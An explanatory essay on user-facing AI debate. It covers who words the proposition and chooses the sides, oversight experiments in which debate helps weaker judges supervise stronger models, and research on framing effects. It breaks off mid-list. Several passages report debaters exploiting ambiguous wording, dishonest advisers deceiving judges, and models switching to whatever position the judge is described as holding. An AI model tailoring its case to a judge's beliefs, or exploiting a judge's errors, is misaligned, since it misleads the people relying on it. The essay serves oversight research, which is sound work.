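# Who frames the question and chooses the sides when AIs debate for a user

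## What has to be settled before two AIs can debate?

In a user-facing AI debate, two or more AI systems argue for different answers to a question in front of a person who wants to form a view on it. That person is the judge, although in some experiments an AI model judges instead. Each answer that a system argues for is a side. The proposition is the sentence under debate, in the exact words that the debaters and the judge see. Before the debate starts, someone has to write the proposition and pick the sides. This agenda-setter could be the user, the company behind the service, an outside body or an AI system.

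The case for such debates starts with how persuasive AI systems are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. They found that AI systems shifted opinions on policy more than championship debaters did, and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to a charity. Participants had little defence, because how inaccurate a persuader's case was barely affected whether they felt that their partner had made things up.

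Someone who consults a single AI hears one case and cannot easily see what it leaves out. Debate researchers call this arrangement consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question it. When Julian Michael and colleagues tested this with human advisers in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the dishonest ones deceived their judges 40% of the time. An opponent with a reason to attack the adviser's case might expose what the adviser hides. Some evidence supports this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after an AI debate, but did not improve after consultancy. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Among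 369 people who judged AI debates about detective stories, manipulative tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

An opponent can at least attack anything that the other debater says. The proposition is a different matter, because neither debater wrote it.

### The 2018 debate game

The idea goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, and it began as a way to train AI systems. Developers can train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, but only as long as the behaviour is simple enough for people to judge. The announcement that went with the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the remedy to expert witnesses in front of a jury. Jurors who could never do the experts' work may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument. The game runs as follows:

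1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states its own answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. The judge's instructions might be to choose the agent that said the most useful true thing.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

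The argument for debate depends on the paper's central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent that lies makes it easy for its opponent to win, and both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting and list reasons it might fail, the first being that people may believe whatever they want to hear.

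One of the paper's examples, about counting prime numbers, shows why refuting a lie can be easier than telling one. Alice says how many primes there are below some enormous number, too many for any judge to recount. Bob thinks her total is wrong. Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore expose a false total with some addition and subtraction and one small check.

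The paper turns this into a theorem. Working alone, a judge who can make only quick checks (ones that take polynomial time) can settle problems in the class P, those that can be solved quickly. With one adviser who proposes a solution to check, the limit rises to the class NP. With two perfect debaters, it rises to PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The paper offers this as an analogy, since human judges make errors and real debaters are not perfect. The theorem also applies only to statements that are either true or false, so one of the two possible verdicts has to be right.

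The paper notes that the agents can stop after step 2 once training is over, so the user asks a question and gets an answer without a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also uses debate as a training method. A model learned to solve mathematics problems while a critic argued that its solutions were wrong and a weaker AI judged. The model's peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher than without the critic. The problems came from an existing collection, and each solution was either right or wrong. A user-facing debate keeps steps 3 and 4 and makes the user the judge, but the user's question may be less clearly defined and may not have a clear right or wrong answer.

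The other feature is that the question is given at the start. The judge sees the question, the answers and the statements, which the paper writes as (*q*, *a*, *s*). The agents choose *a* and *s*, so competition puts pressure on both, but nothing in the game puts pressure on *q*. The central claim doesn't help here, because a question can be loaded or too narrow without being a lie.

The paper's one experiment gives an idea of how much the choice of sides can matter. Two AI agents looked at a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When one honest agent and one liar chose the pixels, the honest agent won 74.4% of the time if the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit and the judge could name any of the ten digits. It won 88.9% of the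 time when both agents had to name their digit at the outset and the judge chose only between those two. Limiting the judge to two fixed answers therefore helped a lot, but it was safe only because the researchers had made one agent honest, so the true digit was always one of the two. If both digits had been wrong, the judge could not have answered correctly, however well the agents argued.

### One traffic problem, three debates

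Most questions that people bring to an AI service come without that guarantee. Suppose a resident asks what the town should do about traffic in its centre. The service could set up a debate on any of these propositions:

- Should the town ban cars from the centre?
- Should the town ban cars from the centre or build a car park?
- How should the town reduce traffic in the centre?

Suppose also that the best answer happens to be a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times.

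In the first debate, one AI argues for the ban and the other against it. These sides form an exhaustive pair, meaning that one of them must be right, as with any claim and its exact denial. Logicians call such a pair contradictory. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also used an exhaustive pair, with one AI arguing that a claim was true and the other that it was false. The "no" side includes the charge, but neither AI is assigned to argue for it. The debater against the ban may propose the charge as a better idea or argue that the traffic is not so bad, whichever looks more likely to win. A resident who agrees with "no" has ruled out one policy but may have learned nothing about the charge.

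The second debate is worse for the charge, which is now an excluded option, an answer that no debater is assigned or allowed to defend. Ban and car park are a non-exhaustive pair, so both can be wrong. Both AIs could argue truthfully throughout and still leave the resident with the wrong policy. The word "or" also makes it easy to overlook doing both, for example by closing the centre to cars and putting a car park at its edge.

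The third proposition allows the charge as an answer but does not assign a debater to argue for it, because an open question has no sides until someone picks them. If there are five serious proposals and two debaters each defend one, no one argues for the other three.

### The decisions that come before the first argument

For each of these debates the agenda-setter has to settle five things:

1. the words of the proposition;
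2. which answers are admissible;
3. which of the admissible answers get an advocate;
4. which debater argues for which answer;
5. what stands if the judge remains undecided.

The wording of the question can bias a debate even when the sides stay the same. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two ways this happens. Equivalence framing describes the same facts in logically equivalent words, such as 5% unemployment or 95% employment. Emphasis framing draws attention to one consideration instead of another, such as free speech or public safety when describing a Ku Klux Klan rally. The line between the two is not perfectly clean. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, points out that logically equivalent descriptions can still carry different information, because the choice between them suggests what the speaker thinks.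 Someone who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that a third do not, probably likes the policy. A resident who reads "Should the town free its centre from cars?" could likewise infer the service's opinion before either debater begins.

Wording can also introduce a presupposition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes as information that a speaker marks as taken for granted. Under a test that another entry in the encyclopedia takes from the logicians Belnap and Steel, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. "How should the town reduce traffic?" presupposes that the town should reduce traffic. A shopkeeper who likes the centre busy can reject the question, but philosophers call that a corrective answer, and most of them do not count it as a direct one. Presuppositions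 are also hard to remove once a debate has started. According to a course handout from Stanford University, speakers sometimes use them to signal what is and is not up for debate, and an ordinary denial does not challenge them. For example, an AI that replies "no, a charge would not work" has still accepted that the town should reduce traffic.

The third proposition excludes an answer that the first one allows, even though it looked the most open of the three. A debater can oppose a ban by arguing that traffic should be left alone, but that doesn't answer the question of how to reduce traffic. Every wording excludes some answers, so whoever sets the agenda partly decides which answers are admissible by choosing the words.

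Whether an admissible answer gets an advocate depends partly on which positions the AI systems will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is a source of power for AI companies, which could tilt a dispute by deciding which positions their models will defend, even if both sides have equally capable systems. In the traffic case, a model that declined to argue for a car ban would remove the ban from all three debates, however the proposition was worded.

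User-facing debates can differ from the 2018 game in how sides are chosen. Sides are open when each debater picks its own position and assigned when the organiser hands the positions out. The 2018 agents had open sides, and Irving and colleagues count this as a strength because no agent has to defend something false. Open sides also let debaters get around a bad proposition. Given "ban cars or build a car park?", an agent with a free choice could answer "neither, bring in a charge" and try to win with that, while an agent with an assigned side could not.

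Assigning sides ensures that the resident hears two different cases, but one may be argued more persuasively than the other. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, although arguing the opposite could produce more elaborate and better arguments. If the model behind both debaters leans toward the ban, the debater defending the ban may be more persuasive. Speaking order could also favor one side. To address this, the 2018 paper suggests having the agents make their statements simultaneously, or holding two debates so that each agent goes first once. Both remedies make the debate fairer to the two assigned sides, but neither adds a third.

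The default, meaning the answer a user falls back on when unsure, is the decision most likely to go unnoticed. In the debate on whether to ban cars, a resident who is still unsure at the end will probably fall back on no ban, so the "no" side can win by raising enough doubt. The debate between a ban and a car park has no obvious default, and the format pushes an unsure resident toward one of two options that somebody else chose. The 2018 game partly addressed this by letting an agent argue that nobody can know, for instance because the options are too different to compare. The judge was supposed to reward the agent if it argued this successfully. When sides are assigned, no one argues that nobody can know unless the agenda-setter gives an agent that side.

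## Who sets the question and the sides in the AI debates tried so far?

In most AI debates run so far, researchers have picked or written the question, chosen the two answers to be defended, and usually told each debater which one to defend. They kept this control because they need to know which answer is right to test whether a debate helps a judge. Most experiments therefore use questions that somebody has already answered. A few tools for the public let the user choose the question.

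### A right answer and a distractor

The early experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a reading test that asks multiple-choice questions about long texts, with four answers to each. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* kept only the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often labelled the best distractor. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, who had read the science-fiction story behind the question. The judges saw only the short extracts from the story that the debaters quoted. They picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of sessions with a single human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than a single adviser.

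Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same test and got better results from AI debaters. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. Human judges were right 88% of the time after an AI debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help.

In both experiments, judges had no way to record that they thought both answers were wrong. This did no harm, because the researchers had discarded only wrong answers, so the two that remained always included a correct one.

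Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the method to nine sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, science and logic, with AI models as judges. When a question had several wrong answers, they picked one at random. They left out one test's business ethics questions because these lacked clearly right and wrong answers. Debate beat consultancy throughout. However, when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

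Some ambiguous questions got through anyway. The researchers read 12 debates in which their best AI judge had got a question wrong on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer won by reading it in a way that suited that answer. Twelve failures can't show how common this is, but they show that a debater can exploit loose wording even after researchers have fixed the two answers. The judge could not ask what the question meant because these debates did not allow judges to speak.

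### Letting a debater choose its answer

Kenton and colleagues also introduced open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers and the other has to defend the remaining one. They wanted to find out how easily a model that favours a wrong answer can persuade a weaker judge to accept it.

The researchers reused existing debates instead of running new ones. They asked the debater model each question directly, then treated the debater that had argued for the model's answer as the protagonist. They compared the results with open consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the answer it prefers.

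The model chose the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When it was right, judges were slightly less accurate with an opponent than without one. When it was wrong, they were much more accurate with an opponent. Overall accuracy was no higher than in open consultancy, which makes sense given that the model was usually right.

In open debate, the protagonist can choose only between two answers supplied by the researchers. Kenton and colleagues suggested a freer version in which both debaters choose an answer and may choose the same one.

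Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the supplied answers. One model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then decides whether to agree with it, and a weaker AI judge rules the solution correct or incorrect. The models used as proposers solved only 60% to 74% of the tasks when working alone, so the judge often faced a wrong solution and no one offered the right one. The judge could still give a correct verdict, because every solution is either correct or incorrect, but a judge who rejects a solution does not learn the right one.

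Elasky and colleagues tried five pairs of models. In three of them, the critic improved the judge's marking by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. It made no measurable difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement.

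In their 2026 work on training, Kenton and colleagues warn that a critic of this kind may learn to exploit the judge's errors unless it is constrained.

### True-or-false claims about COVID-19

The experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* comes closer to something a member of the public might use. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. A judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, one for "true" and one for "false", and the judge could question either. In the consultancy sessions, a single GPT-4o argued for an answer the researchers assigned at random. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind, averaging about 11 minutes.

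Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Most of that gap came from the people with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. The sceptics improved with both methods, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant for them.

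The comparison favors debate because the researchers chose the consultant's side, in effect, by coin toss. In their results, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. By a rough estimate, judges would do about as well as they did with debate if the consultant were right seven times out of ten and they reacted to it in the same way. Many AI systems are probably right more often than that on checkable questions.

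Debate did protect against a bad adviser. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

The claims came from CheckCOVID, a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. The researchers had GPT-4o screen them against six criteria:

1. A false version of the claim would be plausible.
2. People's prior beliefs could affect how they judge it.
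3. Reliable sources can verify it.
4. Its style does not give the answer away.
5. It reflects a question that experts really face.
6. The answer does not depend heavily on the date.

The researchers then chose the final 121 claims by hand. An example of the kind they wanted is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

These are sensible criteria for a test, and the third is hard to avoid. But they exclude much of what people argued about during the pandemic. Whether governments should have closed schools depends partly on how to weigh children's education against infections, and no journal article can settle that. The screening would probably also exclude claims that experts still disputed or whose answers changed as evidence came in. The researchers also ran the test with AI judges on claims about climate change, but those came from another fact-checking collection.

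The screening also meant that nobody in the experiment had to write a proposition. If a real user asked "do masks work?", someone would have to turn that into a claim about a particular kind of mask, setting and outcome, and the choice could determine whether the claim was true. The 70.1% figure applies to judges who received a precise claim at the start.

### Keeping the debaters apart

Carro and colleagues wrote their own propositions for the 2026 experiment. They chose ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes, and ten narrower points within each. For each point, they took a true statement from a reliable source and wrote a false one of similar length and detail. No subject expert checked the resulting 100 pairs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and the judges had to choose one statement before the debate and again afterwards.

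The experiment gathered 507 human judgements across five conditions, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only 92 of them. The debate raised the number of people who were right from 38 to 53, only somewhat better than the 46 or so expected from guessing. Most of the gain came from people who had started with a false belief about the general topic, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Other participants read a debate before discussing it in a group. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, but that rise was not statistically significant.

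One rule of this experiment matters a great deal for user-facing debates. A true statement and a false one written in this way need not contradict each other. In the pair about the pandemic and black holes, the true statement is that COVID-19 prevented a telescope project from capturing a new image of a particular black hole in 2020. The false one is that work on imaging black holes stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and a perceived lack of progress. In both, the pandemic disrupts black hole imaging, so a debater with the false statement could talk about the pandemic, leave out the lack of progress and argue much the same thing as its opponent.

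Carro and colleagues anticipated that the two debaters might converge on a shared position and express it in different words, because developers train these models to be truthful. They therefore required each debater to argue in line with a broader claim behind its statement. For black holes, the broader claims were that scientists have captured an image of one and that capturing such an image is impossible. Those claims cannot both be true, so the rule created a disagreement that the original statements did not guarantee.

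A debate about American policy in the 1970s on supersonic airliners illustrates the rule. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. The false one was that it funded exploratory research, then shifted its priorities after concluding that such flights were not viable. A government could do both, but the debater with the false statement also had to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. It therefore argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," although its assigned statement did not require that argument.

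The rule makes sense in an experiment, because a judge cannot choose between two debaters who agree. For a user, however, agreement between two AIs told to disagree could be the most useful result. It might mean that the facts are not in dispute, or that someone worded the proposition badly. A service that copied the rule would hide this agreement from the user and present a disagreement that its own instructions had produced.

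Letting debaters concede may also help the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models answer expert-level questions and kept only the cases where they disagreed and one was right. When each model had to defend its first answer to the end, a weaker AI judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as choosing between the two answers at random. When the models could look for the point where they really disagreed and adopt each other's answers, the judge was right 62.1% of the time.

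Permission to concede may not be the only reason for the better results, since the second procedure also told the models to work together to find the truth. Allowing concessions also carries a risk, because if both models settle on the wrong answer, the judge will probably accept it. Each model could only keep its own answer or take the other's, so the discussion could not produce a third answer.

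### Questions with no right answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried debate on questions that have no agreed answer. They collected 300, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to four models in its original wording and in a paraphrase, and discarded it if any model changed its position, which left 145. The screening suited their purpose because they wanted debaters with stable beliefs, but it removed more than half of the questions, all because a model's answer depended on the wording.

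In some of the debates, one model chose which of two supplied positions to defend, and its opponent got the other. Before it chose, the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's own view. The models then often switched to the position that suited the judge, but they rarely switched when they were given no description. The judge was another AI instructed to be objective, so the models were responding to the description alone.

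This counts against open sides when the user is the judge. With open sides, a debater doesn't have to defend something false. But an AI service may know a lot about its user from earlier conversations, so a debater could try to win by picking whatever the user already believes. The user still hears both cases if the other debater must take the opposite position, but may hear the same opinion twice if both debaters are free to choose.

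Assigned sides avoid that problem, but some positions are easier to defend than others. One of the dilemmas asks whether a judge in a criminal case should take a bribe to let a clearly guilty defendant go, and the debater assigned to argue for the bribe has a much harder case to make. The researchers had each model argue both positions on every question so that this imbalance wouldn't distort their comparison of models, but that does little for a user who sees only one debate.

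In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the AI judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different models arguing each side. On average it chose the same position 84.5% of the time, so the result usually depended more on which two positions were available than on which model argued for them. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own prior beliefs played a large part. These results come from a single AI judge, and people may be easier or harder to persuade.

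### Tools that start from the user's question

Public tools let the user set the question. In the default mode of *agora*, an early-stage open-source project, the user types a question and the software assigns opposing positions to two AI agents. A third agent judges the debate, with instructions to point out real uncertainty instead of forcing a verdict. A fourth audits the judge, for example by checking whether it favored the better writer over the better argument. None of the four agents is assigned to check the user's question.

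The project's examples suggest why that might be useful. One, whether cities should ban cars, has the same problem as the car-ban debate in the traffic example. Another is whether Versailles was the cause of the Second World War. An agent arguing "no" could say that something else was the cause, or that the war had no single cause. These conclusions are quite different, and a user who sides with "no" may not notice which one the agent defended.

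*agora* offers a way around this with a mode called Panel, which gives three to five agents distinct positions. Its developers recommend Panel for political, ethical and policy questions, where they think two-sided framing is usually part of the problem. But the user has to select this mode before hearing any arguments, and someone who believes the car question has two sides will probably choose the two-sided debate.

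*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes another tool, in which the user proposes a topic and an AI moderator sets much of the agenda by defining the topic's scope and the rules and structure of the discussion. Two other models then discuss the topic with the user. They have no fixed sides, can introduce new perspectives and can revise their proposals in response to criticism. The moderator brings the user in at least once every three turns, so the user can object to the way the discussion is going. All 12 participants in a trial agreed that the system helped them consider multiple perspectives. That is encouraging, but people can feel they have heard a wide range of views without knowing what the moderator left out of the scope.

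Model Council, from the AI search company Perplexity, is simpler. It sends one question to several models and assigns no sides. If the models all give the same answer, no model has the task of opposing it, but any disagreement comes from the models rather than from their instructions.

The designs differ in who makes the main decisions and in whether the judge can reject both sides:

| Design | Who worded the question | Who picked the sides | Was "neither" possible? |
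|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Makers of a reading test | Researchers | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Makers of the same test | Researchers | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, open debate | Makers of nine question sets | Researchers supplied two answers, and one model's preference decided the protagonist's | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | Makers of coding and logic tasks | The proposer wrote an answer and the critic chose whether to oppose it | The judge could reject the only answer |
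| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Makers of a fact-checking collection | Researchers, as "true" and "false" | No |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Researchers | Researchers | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Makers of expert-level tests | The two models, through their first answers | No debater could argue for it |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Makers of three question sets, with some rewording by researchers | Researchers supplied two positions, and in some debates one model chose between them | No |
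| *agora*, default mode | The user | The software | The AI judge can leave the question open |
| Turkstra and colleagues | The user, with an AI moderator setting the scope | Nobody | Yes |

### What the accuracy figures cover

Most of the percentages from these experiments measure how often a judge picks the right answer out of two. Guessing scores about 50%, so 57.6% is a much weaker result than it may sound. The score also depends on how tempting the wrong answer is, which the researchers decided. Khan and colleagues used the best available distractor, Kenton and colleagues often took a wrong answer at random, and Carro and colleagues wrote their own. Before any debate, people scored 60% in Khan's experiment and 41.3% in Carro's. It therefore makes little sense to rank the debate formats by their final scores, and the improvement within each experiment is more informative.

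The results apply best when a user asks whether a specific, clearly worded factual claim is true and good sources exist. The two experiments in which people judged such claims, about science and medicine, found gains of 6.9 and 16.3 percentage points. Debate could help with fact-checking, although a reliable single AI might do as well or better.

They carry over much less well to a question such as what a town should do about its traffic, where nobody has made sure that one of the two answers is right. The user's question may also be ambiguous or rest on a false assumption, and researchers try to remove questions with those defects.

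Carro and colleagues say that most debate experiments avoid politically polarised topics partly because a question that involves values may have no right answer to score against. They add that a debate on such a topic might change someone's mind without improving their judgement, and that testing it would need other measures, such as bias and fairness. A company that cited 70% or 88% accuracy to advertise a debate feature for political questions would be relying on experiments about pandemic facts and science-fiction stories, in which each question had been turned into two sides before the first judge took part.

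## Does the wording of a proposition sway people who hear both sides?

In the experiments where people judged AI debates, everyone who judged a given question read the same wording, so the results can't show whether a different wording would have changed the verdicts. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied the effects of wording for decades, mostly with people who read one version of a question and heard no arguments. Wording often changed those people's answers a lot. It had much less effect when people also saw the opposing framing. That is good news for user-facing debates, but a debater can correct only some of the ways a proposition misleads.

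### The disease problem

The best-known experiment is from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

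Other students read the same story with the outcomes given as deaths. Now 400 people would die for certain under the first program, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. If 200 out of 600 people live, 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. Their answers were almost mirror images:

| Wording | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
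|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 22% | 78% |

Expertise does not seem to be much of a defence, since Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this shift in preference with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of lives saved and the harm of lives lost both grow with the square root of their number. Saving 200 people is then worth about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so the certain outcome looks better. With deaths, the certain loss of 400 people counts as −20 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 as about −16.3,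 so the gamble looks less bad. The two versions describe the same outcomes from different reference points.

A debate proposition can set a reference point too. "Should the town ban cars from the centre?" starts from today's streets, so drivers lose their access and everyone else gains cleaner air. If the centre were already free of cars, the town would be asking whether to let them in, and people would stand to lose the clean air. In prospect theory, losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, so whatever the town already has gets an advantage.

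Wording can also focus people on one part of a problem. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a vaccine that cuts the risk of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully protecting against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of cases. The protection is the same, but the first description makes it easy to forget the second strain. A promise that a ban would end traffic in the centre might appeal for the same reason, even if the cars moved to the next street.

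### Forbidding and not allowing

Most debate propositions ask whether somebody should do something, rather than involving gambles with stated odds, and the closest evidence for these comes from opinion polls. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Refusing to allow a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the choice of verb changed the result by 16 percentage points. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same asymmetry in the 1970s.

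*The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (Holleman, 1999) reports two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on ethnic groups. Questions using "forbid" and "allow" measured the same underlying attitude, but people expressed that attitude differently on the answer scale. This suggests that "forbid" changes people's answers without making them more tolerant. Some people apparently would say no both to forbidding a thing and to allowing it, perhaps because they have no strong view and both verbs sound like a commitment.

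This matters for debates because the effect seems to arise when people answer. Even if two AIs described a policy on cars fairly in every possible way and left a resident with a settled opinion, the resident would still have to give a verdict on a sentence containing "ban" or "allow". If the polling results carry over, fewer residents will say yes to banning cars than will say no to allowing them. A service that counted the verdicts might then report a majority for or against a ban because of the verb. More arguments might not help much, except by leaving fewer people undecided.

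### When the wording is itself evidence

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that people who respond to wording aren't necessarily making a mistake, since the speaker's choice of words can itself be informative. They proposed a stricter standard, information equivalence, which two descriptions meet only when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. It is irrational to respond differently to two wordings only when they meet that standard.

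Two wordings, A and B, may have the same truth conditions, but a speaker's choice between them can still be evidence about some fact C that matters to the decision. Suppose speakers use A more often when C is true than when it is false. Someone who hears A should then think C more likely, and someone who hears B should think it less likely.

Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes one of their experiments, in which participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and reported the result. The die had one black side for some participants and five for others. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

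A listener can use this to infer which die was used. Suppose someone thinks both dice are equally likely and hears that the die came up black three times out of six. The chance that it had only one black side is then 83 / (83 + 36), or about 70%. If the speaker had said "white three times out of six", the chance would be 17 / (17 + 64), or about 21%. A sensible listener therefore learns different things from two reports of the same rolls.

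Listeners pick up on such cues, often without noticing. In another experiment, researchers gave participants one full glass of water and one empty one. They asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants were more likely to choose the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Follow-up questions showed that they had not guessed the experiment's purpose.

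Wording can also act as a recommendation. Participants read about either an impressive or an incompetent research team, both with the same success rate, and then described the team to an imaginary supervisor. They were much more likely to give the success rate for the impressive team and the failure rate for the incompetent one. So a listener who hears the success rate has some reason to think well of the team.

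This reply works best when a description gives a single proportion that can be worded two ways, such as 80% survival or 20% mortality for a treatment, or 75% lean or 25% fat for beef. If a patient doesn't know how deadly such treatments usually are, a doctor who mentions mortality may well be hinting that this one is worse than average.

For the disease problem, Sher and McKenzie say they do not know. They ran a preliminary experiment in which people read a complete description of both programs, chose one, and then described the two for a committee. Among those who preferred the certain outcome, 81% described it as lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. This suggests that wording can reveal a preference. But most people described the gamble with a mixture of lives saved and deaths, whereas the original problem used only one or the other, so the result doesn't show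 what the original wording would reveal.

If wording sways people because they infer information from it, a debater can reduce the effect by giving them that information directly. Suppose a proposition says that shops would keep 80% of their customers after a car ban, rather than that they would lose 20%. A resident might take this as a sign that 80% is better than expected. An opponent should be good at supplying the missing comparison, for example that shops in similar towns kept 90%. Once the resident knows the usual figure, they have much less to infer from the wording.

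What the wording reveals about its author is harder to deal with. If the user typed the question, the wording reveals the user's own leaning, which gives the user no new evidence, though the AI debaters may react to it. If the company's software rewrote the question, the wording may reflect a bias in the software, which the resident could mistake for information about cars. If the software picked between two wordings at random, the choice reveals nothing, so any effect on the verdict is an error. A resident who sees only the finished proposition can't tell which happened.

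People can discount wording when they know that the speaker is working against them. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) paired 146 students. One student in each pair chose how to describe something, and the other guessed from the description. In the first 16 rounds, both scored a point for a correct guess. Speakers chose informative descriptions, and listeners drew the right inferences from them. In the next 16 rounds, the speaker scored only when the listener guessed wrong. Speakers then stopped choosing their words consistently, and listeners stopped drawing inferences from them. Every pair played the cooperative rounds first, so practice or boredom could explain some of the change, but the result makes sense.

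Users know that each debater has a side, so they can treat its choice of words with suspicion. The proposition appears above the debate with no side attached, so it looks like neutral background. Users may therefore be less suspicious of a slanted proposition than of the same slant in a speech. None of these experiments tested that comparison, though it would be easy to test.

### Adding the opposing frame

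Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault pointed out in 2004 that most framing experiments gave people one frame at a time, whereas in politics people usually hear rival ones. In their own experiments, someone asked about a rally by an extremist group might hear an appeal to free speech, an appeal to public safety, or both. People who heard both were more likely to answer in line with the political values they already held.

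That was emphasis framing. In the same year, Druckman ran experiments using problems with logically equivalent wordings, including the disease problem. The usual effects often shrank or disappeared when participants also read the opposite wording or discussed the problem with people who had read it.

Competing frames don't always cancel each other out. In 2007 Chong and Druckman compared arguments that people had rated as strong or weak, on subjects including the control of urban growth. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones did, even when people heard the weak ones more often. Equal speaking time therefore doesn't guarantee an equal contest. If the wording of the proposition gives one side a strong frame, the other debater needs an equally strong one, which may not exist.

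Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, framing had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic studies, where frames competed. They conclude that citizens are more competent than some researchers had thought. The result about attitudes is the relevant one for an AI debate, because a verdict is an opinion. Wording that slightly shifts a user's verdict may not change how they vote or shop.

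Why would a second frame help? Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems suggests part of the answer. They gave 150 students two choices at once:

1. a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
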